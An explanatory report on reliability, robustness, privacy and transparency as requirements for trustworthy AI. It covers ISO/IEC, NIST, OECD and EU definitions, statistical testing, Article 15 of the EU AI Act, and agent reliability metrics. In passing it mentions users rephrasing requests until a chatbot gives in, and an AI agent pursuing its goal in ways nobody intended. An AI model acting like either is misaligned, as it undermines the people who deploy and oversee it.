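# Reliability, robustness, privacy and transparency as requirements for trustworthy AI

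## The requirements and their basic terms

Governments, standards bodies and engineers use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence systems with certain properties. The lists of properties differ, but nearly all include some version of reliability, robustness, privacy and transparency. These requirements apply to a wide range of systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both chatbots and the software that produces a hospital's risk scores.

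A standard definition of trustworthiness is the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary by two of the main international standards organisations. Their joint committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, called for contributions and distilled what they had in common, which may be why the definition commits its readers to so little. Its most important word is "verifiable", which ISO/IEC's notes tie to measurement and objective evidence, so a system that behaves perfectly still falls short if nobody can produce the evidence. "Expectations" is too broad, because people can expect anything, including a diagnostic tool that never errs. This report therefore uses "trustworthiness" to mean the degree to which someone can show that a system meets the justified expectations of the people who use it or whom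 it affects, and "trust" to mean a state of mind in the user.

### Where the lists came from

Reliability is much older than AI. It belongs to dependability engineering, the discipline concerned with whether equipment such as turbines and railway signals will work when somebody needs it. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a catalogue of properties from the European Defence Agency, carries the idea over to AI with little change. Dependability is the ability to "perform as and when required", and engineers measure it by failure rates and numbers of faults. The catalogue's formula for availability, the share of time in which a system is usable, gives the flavour:

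availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

A system that runs for 980 hours between breakdowns and needs 20 hours to come back is available 98% of the time.

ISO/IEC's definition of reliability for systems comes from the same tradition. A reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". According to the notes, the interval can be measured in units such as calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and the conditions include stress levels and maintenance. This is plainly language for machinery, and "failure" is hard to apply to a predictive model. A pump that stops has clearly failed, but if a model gives a patient a 60% risk of getting worse and the patient recovers, the model has not obviously failed, since 40 in every 100 such patients should recover.

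The policy lists came from a different worry, that AI would harm people or that people would refuse to adopt it. In Europe, an advisory body called the High-Level Expert Group on AI circulated a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the following April. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. Ferrario and Hatherley's *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act later turned these requirements into binding duties for high-risk systems. The OECD's member governments adopted five principles of their own, which are not legally binding, six weeks after the guidelines were presented. A 2024 revision of the OECD principles added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely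 retire a system that behaves badly.

The American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics and gives them a structure that the other lists lack. "Valid and reliable" is the basis for the rest, because a system that does not work cannot earn trust by being private or fair. "Accountable and transparent" relates to all the others. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and warns that the characteristics often conflict.

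The list of seven characteristics, part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision. NIST notes on the framework's web page that a White House plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's draft concept note of April 2026 on AI in critical infrastructure still uses the characteristics, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same framework to assess systems that revise their own methods of improvement.

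ISO/IEC's vocabulary covers information technology in general, and its examples of characteristics reflect this. The fifteen it lists include authenticity and usability but not fairness.

| | European Commission expert group (2019) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | NIST (2023) | ISO/IEC (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | No entry; systems should "function appropriately" | "Valid and reliable" | Own entry, two definitions |
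| Robustness | "Technical robustness and safety" | "Robustness, security and safety" | Part of "valid and reliable" | Own entry |
| Privacy | "Privacy and data governance" | Part of the principle on human rights and democratic values | "Privacy-enhanced" | Own entry |
| Transparency | "Transparency", including explanation | "Transparency and explainability" | "Accountable and transparent"; explanation separate | Own entry, two definitions |
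| Also listed | Human oversight, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, accountability | Inclusive growth and well-being, accountability | Safety, security and resilience, fairness | Accountability, accuracy, authenticity, availability, controllability, integrity, quality, resilience, safety, security, usability |

Researchers have tried to merge the lists. In *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) reviewed 183 publications and arrived at six requirements. Reliability is not a separate requirement among them, and robustness is grouped with accuracy. They also distinguish technical requirements such as robustness, which engineers can often check with established metrics and test procedures, from human-centred requirements, which also need ethical, legal and cultural judgement. The following sections examine reliability, robustness, privacy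 and transparency in depth from a technical perspective. Fairness, accountability and human oversight are no less important, but they are discussed only where they relate to these four.

### Models, data and scores

Pu and colleagues start from Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of machine learning, under which a program learns if its performance at some task, on some measure, improves with experience. For a hospital program that flags patients at risk of getting seriously worse within two days, the task is to flag the right patients, and the experience is the records of earlier patients.

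The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes a patient's record (age, pulse, blood results, date of admission) and produces a score between 0 and 1. The training data are the records of past patients and what happened to each of them. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit those outcomes. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit them by memorising, so developers keep the records of some patients out of training and judge the model on these records, which are called the test set.

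A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs and how often each answer is correct for it. For this hospital, it includes how many 80-year-olds with low blood pressure arrive in a month and what share of them deteriorate. A test result estimates performance on the distribution the test set came from. Without further argument, it is little evidence of performance elsewhere. This is why NIST wants every accuracy figure to come with a test set representative of expected use and details of the test method.

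ISO/IEC defines accuracy as closeness to the true value. For a model that sorts patients into two groups, accuracy is the share of patients it puts in the right group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in a test set deteriorated, and the model flagged 80 of them and 90 of the 900 who stayed stable. It sorted 890 patients correctly, the 80 it flagged who deteriorated and the 810 stable patients it did not flag, so its accuracy is 89%.

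- Sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged, is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%.
- Specificity, the share of stable patients whom it left alone, is 810 ÷ 900, or 90%.
- Accuracy is (80 + 810) ÷ 1,000, or 89%.

On the same patients, a model that never flags anybody would have 90% accuracy, one point higher, but a sensitivity of zero. According to the TAID Working Group, accuracy may be adequate when the groups are of similar size but is a poor measure when one of them is rare. This is a problem in medicine, where the group that matters is usually the rare one.

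None of these figures tests whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. That is the job of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to its predictions, 80% of them should turn out correct. For a risk score the condition reads

P(patient deteriorates | score = p) = p, for every value of p,

or in words: collect all the patients with a score of 0.8, and 80 in every 100 of them should get worse. Calibration describes a group of predictions, so no single patient can confirm or refute it. Nor is it enough by itself. A model that gives every patient on this ward a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of them deteriorate, and it is useless for deciding whom to visit first. The reverse also happens. Halve every score of a well-calibrated model and the ranking of patients stays the same, but a doctor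 who reads 0.4 as a 40% risk will underestimate the danger by half.

### One model, five failures

The main concepts are easy to confuse in the abstract, but five ways the same risk model can go wrong show how they differ.

A nurse enters a record and gets a score of 0.62. She enters the identical record again and gets 0.48. If the ward calls a doctor for scores above 0.5, it would call one after the first entry but not after the second. Because nothing about the patient, the record or the ward has changed, this is a failure of reliability, meaning that the model does not perform as required even under the stated conditions. Two equal scores would have shown outcome consistency, which is how far repeated runs of a task end in the same result, right or wrong, but they would not have proved the model reliable. In a variant of the case, the hospital installs a new version of the model between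 the two entries. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for when expert users cannot say why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

Suppose the admissions desk changes its software, and dates start arriving with the day and month swapped. A patient admitted on 3 April is recorded as admitted on 4 March, which adds 30 days to the recorded stay. The score jumps, although the patient hasn't changed and a human reader would probably spot the error. The model lacks robustness, the ability to keep performing acceptably when something disturbs its inputs or surroundings.

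Next, a second hospital buys the model. All its records are clean and all its dates correct, but its patients are younger, and only 20 in 1,000 deteriorate instead of 100. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same, the model will flag 16 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 stable patients. About one alarm in seven will be genuine, against nearly one in two at the first hospital. The difference in patients is an example of distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and those it is used on. Distribution shift is a circumstance rather than a property of the model, and the requirement is that the model should still perform acceptably when it occurs.

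The fourth failure does not affect performance. An outsider who has a copy of one man's record submits it, notices that the score is unusually extreme, and correctly infers that he was among the patients in the training data. If those data came from a specialist cancer clinic, she has learned something about his health that nobody told her. This is a failure of privacy even if the hospital collected every record lawfully. ISO/IEC's definition of privacy now covers such a case. It defines privacy as freedom from intrusion into a person's private life or affairs, and the 2022 text dropped an older clause that limited the term to intrusions resulting from "undue or illegal" gathering and use of data.

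Finally, suppose a ward manager asks which patients the developer tested the model on, and nobody knows or can find a document that says. The model may be excellent, but it lacks transparency, which is the information people need to use a system, check it or contest its output. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or private, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. Transparency in this sense is different from an explanation of why one patient scored 0.62. NIST treats such explanations under separate headings, while the European and OECD lists include them under transparency.

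### Where the official definitions overlap

Published definitions do not always separate these terms in the same way. NIST treats "robustness or generalizability" as a single item, which covers both the swapped dates and the second hospital. ISO/IEC's committee on AI tends to do the same. Jonghong Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page that sets out the committee's definitions side by side, includes a technical report on neural networks that gives "domain change" as the example of what robustness must withstand. The TAID Working Group places performance on slightly shifted data, the ability to recognise very different data, calibration, and resistance to deliberately altered inputs all under reliability, which makes the second hospital a reliability problem. Jeon's matrix has a separate row for calibration, but none of the twenty standards and drafts has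 an entry in it.

Distinguishing robustness from distribution shift is useful because the remedies differ. A programmer can fix the date fault in an afternoon and test the fix by changing the dates in old records. But changing old records can't show how often patients deteriorate in a hospital that supplied none of them.

Reliability has a second official meaning. For cybersecurity, ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The organisations' main AI terminology standard uses this definition, while NIST uses the engineering one. The cybersecurity definition doesn't mention a period of time or any conditions, and a tester needs both, so this report uses the engineering definition. Transparency also has two meanings. The AI terminology standard requires that appropriate information about a system reach the relevant people, whereas a technical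 report on software testing refers to access to the algorithm and the data. A vendor who publishes full test results but keeps the code secret could meet the first definition and not the second.

The AI terminology standard defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under "any" circumstances. The 2022 ISO/IEC trustworthiness vocabulary adopts that definition but changes "any" to "a variety of". No finite set of tests could establish robustness in the original sense, but tests can establish it in the amended sense if someone first specifies which circumstances it covers.

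## From principle to testable requirement

No test can show that a system violates the requirement "the system shall be robust". If a model fails when its inputs are disturbed, the supplier can argue that the disturbance was too unusual, or the damage too small, to count. A testable version includes a specific property, a metric, a threshold, the conditions under which the system must meet that threshold, and the evidence needed to show that it does.

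### The five parts of a requirement

The hospital model from the previous section went wrong when the admissions software swapped the day and the month. To protect against this fault, a hospital can start by requiring that the model still raise its alarms when a record contains a swapped admission date, a much narrower property than robustness in general. The metric could be the share of correctly flagged patients whom the model no longer flags after the swap. The hospital then picks a threshold, say fewer than 1 in 100.

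The conditions take more thought. The hospital might limit the requirement to adult wards, the current admissions software, and records in which one date has its day and month swapped and there is no other fault. A swap can cause an unnoticed error only if the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 dates in the year. The software would reject a swapped 25 April because there is no 25th month, and swapping 4 April doesn't change it.

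To test this, the hospital asks someone outside the developer's team to draw 300 suitable records at random from patients admitted after the developer finished the model, and to score each one again with the date swapped. The requirement is met if no alarm disappears. If 10% of patients deteriorate, the model flags 80% of those, and 36% of admissions fall on a suitable day, the hospital needs about 10,400 admissions to find 300 suitable records.

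A single lost alarm among the 300 is enough to fail this requirement. If the hospital had instead measured the average change in score, a model could pass because most scores barely move, even if the scores of a few very sick patients drop from 0.9 to 0.1. Passing also doesn't show that the model can handle misspelled drug names or missing blood results, which need their own requirements.

### Functional trustworthiness

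The most explicit general scheme for writing such requirements comes from an Austrian paper, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023). It was written for the lawmakers then negotiating the EU's AI Act by two machine-learning researchers and an employee of TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company. In the paper, "functional trustworthiness" means the part of trustworthiness that depends on the learned function rather than the ordinary software around it.

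Nessler and colleagues start from a difference between programming and training. A programmer writes rules with a goal in mind and can sometimes prove them correct. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers at once, and nobody can predict the result analytically. The model may get one input wrong even if it handles three or four inputs around it correctly. Nessler and colleagues conclude that the only way to learn how well such a model works is to measure it, much as medical researchers measure the effect of a drug in a randomised trial. They ask for a domain that a tester can sample, minimum performance derived from risk, and a test on independent random samples.

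The scheme defines the domain by describing in words how somebody could collect one random case at a time, because nobody can write down a formula for the probability of every patient who might arrive at a hospital. For an X-ray model, the description would specify the type of machine, how staff position the patient, and which patients the developer had in mind. It is precise enough when engineers who know the field but did not build the system all understand it the same way. "Patients in European hospitals" would be too vague, but "adults admitted to the general wards of these four hospitals, drawn at random from the admissions list" might be precise enough.

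The minimum performance a model must reach comes from a risk analysis. In conventional engineering, the analyst usually takes the probability of a fault as given and works out the consequences. Nessler and colleagues reverse this for a trained model. The analyst decides how often each harmful error may happen, and that target becomes the threshold. Suppose 1,000 patients a year deteriorate at the hospital, and a missed alarm leads to lasting harm in 1 case in 20 because nurses catch the rest. If the hospital will accept at most five cases of lasting harm a year, the model may miss at most 100 patients, so its sensitivity must be at least 90%. The model from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 80%, would miss 200 and fail. The hospital must still judge whether five is acceptable, because the calculation starts from that number.

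The test then needs fresh cases from the domain. No information about them may reach the training process, whether through correlations with the training data or through what the engineers know. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject an official, fixed test set for certification. Once a pass is worth money, developers will learn what is in the set, and their models will start to fit it. Even without cheating, repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad model will pass by chance. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing and a developer tries 20 bad versions whose failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

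### How many tests are enough

The size of the test follows from the threshold. Let p be the true failure rate. One random case goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect run satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

where the last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 tests bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, which is where the 300 records in the date requirement came from. To show fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests (2,995, to be exact).

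The 95% means that a system that fails at least 1 time in 1,000 will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that has passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what share of the submitted systems are bad.

A test plan can allow for some failures, at a price:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure | Tests with two failures |
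|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

The tester has to choose the column before starting. Someone who plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 4,700 has given the system two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would pass this improvised test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

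The rule also often rejects systems that meet the requirement. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases, ten times better than the threshold, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 test cases. A model twice as good as required fails the test more than three times in four. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing must either build something far better than the requirement or run a larger test that allows some failures.

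All of this assumes that the test cases are independent. If a tester takes ten records from each of 300 patients, and the model gets either all of a patient's records right or all of them wrong, the 3,000 records count as only 300 independent tests. The bound is then 1% instead of 0.1%. Testing must also be repeated for every new version, because according to Nessler and colleagues only a new test can measure the effect of a change. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of effort and consider it unavoidable for many applications, but they would let testers draw more cases from critical regions, or use some synthetic ones, if a precise mathematical argument supports it.

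Testing a system on a random sample reveals little about how it will handle people who are trying to make it fail, as Nessler and colleagues point out for chatbots. A tester can sample typical first questions and count the bad answers, but a user who keeps rephrasing a request until the chatbot gives in is searching for a failure, and a low failure rate on typical questions doesn't predict how long that search will take. The scheme also doesn't test privacy, which the paper leaves to data management. So the paper's statement that trustworthy and untrustworthy systems differ "exclusively" in the definition of the domain and the test on it goes too far, even by its own account. TÜV Austria sells the kind of assessment the paper recommends, but that doesn't affect the mathematics. For the ordinary question of how often a model gets things wrong in a known setting, it is hard to see what could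 replace such a test.

### What Article 15 demands

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The hospital model would probably count too, as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. Providers can usually assess their own systems, but some products need an outside assessor.

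Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and the article lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures.

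Of the five parts of a requirement, the article supplies little beyond the properties. The provider chooses the metric, defines the intended purpose that determines the conditions, and writes the technical documentation that serves as evidence. The threshold is "appropriate", except for resilience, where it is "as possible", which doesn't set a level. To prove a breach of the resilience duty, an authority would presumably have to show that the provider could have built something more resilient.

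The vagueness is deliberate, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) traces it to the way the EU regulates products in general. The law states the result a lift or a machine must achieve, and technical standards fill in the details, so lawmakers need not amend the law whenever the technology changes. "Accuracy" in Article 15 is similarly broad. The Commission explained in its request for standards that the term means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, rather than the statistical measure of the same name. No single number could serve for both a skin cancer detector and a program that filters job applications. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the approach will work as well for AI as it has for lifts, because what counts as good performance depends so much on context and value judgements.

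For some systems, defining accuracy is difficult even before anyone sets a threshold. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that accuracy presupposes a standard of correctness. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might have to allocate scarce housing assistance by weighing efficiency against equity and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. Consistency doesn't solve this problem, because in practice testers measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents better, but they criticise the Act for treating it mainly as resistance to technical faults. Protections against such faults, such as backup servers, don't prevent an agent from pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended.

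### Choosing the metric, the data and the threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the detection of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as their running example, and it helps clarify what a provider has to decide. One app's makers advertised an accuracy of 99.8%. If 2 people in 1,000 have a melanoma, a program that classifies everyone as healthy is also 99.8% accurate.

So the choice of metric is partly a choice about which errors matter. Plain accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless referral as equally bad. Providers can report sensitivity (also called recall) next to precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, or they can combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Combining them hides the decision. The hospital model, which catches 80 of 100 deteriorating patients and raises 90 false alarms, has an F1 score of 0.59. A second model that catches only 47 of the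 100 and raises 12 false alarms has the same score. Whether the two are equally good depends on how many false alarms one missed patient is worth:

cost = (missed patients × weight) + false alarms

The first model misses 20 patients and the second 53. If a missed patient counts the same as a wasted appointment, a weight of 1, the second model is better, with 65 errors against 110. Once the weight exceeds about 2.4, the first is better. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that even using such a weight is controversial, because it assumes that a death and a wasted appointment belong on the same scale. Reporting the two figures separately only postpones that assumption, because the provider must then set a threshold for each.

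When setting aside test data, developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the shares of certain groups, such as men and women, the same in every part of the data. This gets harder with each added characteristic. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and two outcomes make 100 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 people contains ten per combination on average, and far fewer where the outcome is rare. Ten cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A developer who balances each characteristic separately can end up with almost no data on older Black women without noticing. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend to use the system, but someone still has to decide which groups to look for. In melanoma data, one patient may also contribute several images. If some of them are in the training data and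 others in the test set, the result is a less reliable guide to performance on new patients.

The obvious benchmark for the threshold is a human doing the same job. But dermatologists differ, and it isn't clear whether a model should match the average one or the best. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the model's role. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up of high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologist. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, somewhat lower performance may be enough. If the system does something that nobody did before, there is no benchmark, and the provider has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable. The provider should also say whether the threshold applies to the estimate itself or to the lower end of its confidence interval. On 100 deteriorating patients, a measured sensitivity of 80%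 has a 95% interval from roughly 71% to 87%, so the estimate would meet a threshold of 75% but the lower end of the interval would not.

### The state of the European standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to make these decisions easier. A provider who follows a standard cited in the Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, according to a 2024 brief from the JRC, the European Commission's research service. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that each cited standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act. The standards are voluntary, but a provider who does not use them must show compliance another way.

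Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are late in delivering the standards. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the high-risk rules were due to apply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary fast track, which it called exceptional, under which delayed drafts skip the usual formal vote if the public enquiry goes well.

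It was not enough, and in July 2026 the EU changed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay in the standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to the Council's statement, republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Article 15 is therefore law but does not yet bind anyone. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where rules for a sector, such as medical devices, already contain similar ones.

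By October 2026 the Official Journal had cited one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. Following the standard gives a provider a presumption that its procedures are in order, but not that its model is accurate or robust.

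The standards work on accuracy and robustness took its present form only recently. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote their paper, they expected a single standard to cover both properties, as Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. DIN, the German standards institute, has separate *AI trustworthiness framework* entries for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5). Both projects began on 4 August 2026, more than a year after the first deadline for the whole set of standards.

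Even when finished, the two standards will probably not contain the missing thresholds. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summary, the accuracy draft will offer terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A text that covers both tumours and job applications can hardly set an acceptable error rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to describe how to select, measure and document metrics, and to leave the value judgements to providers and eventually to the authorities. Narrower standards for computer vision and language processing are on the way, but they too cover evaluation methods.

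### Certificates already on offer

Companies can already buy certificates, though what these certify varies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. Portail Qualité also lists ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the bodies that audit and certify such systems. A management system certificate is evidence about how a company works, but a company with good procedures can still produce a model that doesn't meet its threshold.

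TÜV Austria certifies the product as well. It developed a catalogue of criteria with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and tested it in pilot projects. In 2023 Nessler and colleagues described the result as the only commercial certificate that covered both the development process and the quality of the finished system. They also reported that even advanced developers struggled to document the domain, thresholds and test in a form an auditor could check. Neither certificate gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

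### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The law sorts systems by risk, requires providers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and treats the resulting systems as trustworthy. But the research they review on trust in institutions describes trust as more complicated than a judgement about risk. They conclude that the EU has adopted a simplistic notion of trust and is overselling what its law can do, and that people may end up trusting AI systems more or less than they should.

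In practice, a system whose risks are judged acceptable may not be trustworthy to everyone it affects. Suppose the hospital decides that five harmed patients a year are acceptable because the old paper system harmed twelve. That may be sensible, but if all five come from the small group of patients who speak no German, those patients have good reason not to trust the model, even though the total has fallen. They also had no part in the decision. Article 9 of the Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify by whom. Since risk management is the provider's job, the first judgement falls to the company that wants to sell the system. The Commission's overview page also lends some support to the charge of overselling, since it states that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

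The best reply is that acceptable risk and trustworthiness are different things, and that a product safety law has to define the first. An authority must be able to say whether a product may be sold, but it can't order people to trust it. For Nessler and colleagues, acceptable risk sets the threshold, and a system is trustworthy if someone can show that it meets that threshold in the stated conditions. A system with a low risk that nobody has demonstrated is therefore not trustworthy, and neither is one with well-documented performance below the threshold. On this view, the Act sets a minimum, and its mistake is mostly in how it is presented.

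The reply is convincing only if the affected people could reasonably accept the threshold. If "justified expectations" means only what the provider finds acceptable, the objection still holds. It would help to set separate thresholds for the groups most likely to suffer and to require that the reasoning behind them be published.

### Passing the checklist without the property

A more practical objection is that a provider can complete all the required paperwork and still sell a bad system. Nessler and colleagues raised this about the 2023 draft, which they thought required a huge volume of documentation without setting any testable level of quality. The final Act kept the draft's open wording.

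A provider could choose accuracy as its metric, set the threshold at 85%, test on 1,000 recent patients from the intended hospital and document all of this. The model from the previous section that never flags anybody would still pass, because its accuracy is 90%. The five-part form guarantees that a requirement can be failed, but not that systems lacking the required property will fail it. Somebody also has to check that the metric measures that property.

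Rules about training data have the same weakness, according to Nessler and colleagues. A representative training set does not guarantee a fair model, although many people believe it does. Training does not give every record equal influence on the result, so a model can treat a group badly even when the group appears in the data in exactly the right proportion. Nessler and colleagues would let developers compose the training set as they like and test the finished model for the required property.

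Documentation exposes bad choices to people who can challenge them. The Act requires providers to justify their metrics as well as name them, and any competent reviewer would reject plain accuracy as the metric for a rare condition. This safeguard depends heavily on the reviewer, but most providers assess themselves, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outside auditors and authorities may lack the access and resources to reconstruct why a developer chose one metric over another.

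Checklists can also be useful before any authority is involved. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for recruitment software, developed with a bank's developers and compliance staff. The questions are meant to help a provider collect evidence and think critically about its design. The system considered in the paper uses a general-purpose model bought from another company to read applications, score the applicants and draw up a shortlist. The provider of the recruitment software is responsible for compliance, but the model's developer holds some of the technical information the provider needs and may keep it secret. The provider can still test how the finished software performs on its own sample of applications, but it may have no evidence to offer about how the developer built the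 model.

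## Reliability under unchanged conditions

Engineers usually express reliability as a probability, such as the chance that a pump runs for 1,000 hours without stopping. For software that handles requests, the number of requests is often a better unit than hours. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out that average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, shows what a system can do but not how dependably it does it.

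### Two agents with the same average

Suppose an airline tests two AI agents that process refund requests. Agent A always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task, and each attempt is independent of the last. A benchmark that runs each task once will score both agents at about 90%.

The difference appears when the airline runs every task several times. Let p be an agent's chance of success on a particular task. Two common measures are

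pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks

One measure is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and another is the chance that at least one does. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, so its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Agent A's chance is still 90%, because it always succeeds at the 90% of tasks it can do.

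| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| pass@8 | 90% | 99.999999% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

If someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, as programmers can with automatic tests, pass@k is the relevant figure and agent B is better. Refunds take effect at once, so pass^k matters more for them. Agent A's failures are also easier to manage, since the airline can find out which requests the agent gets wrong and send those to a person.

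The formula for outcome consistency, in the last row, is based on how much the results vary. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so

outcome consistency = the average of 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0, so an agent that fails at everything has a perfect score. The lowest possible score also depends on accuracy. For an agent with average accuracy a, it is (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0 at 50%. Agent B is as inconsistent as its accuracy allows.

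Testing each task only a few times makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, agent B would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots and most AI agents, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Users can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that the draws repeat. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), people commonly assume temperature zero and a fixed seed are enough to make results reproducible.

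They are not, because of the way computers do arithmetic. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each step. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The graphics chips (GPUs) that run a language model split its long sums into parts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, rejects the popular explanation that answers vary mainly because these parts finish in an unpredictable order. Most of the individual operations give the same result every time if the input has the same shape.

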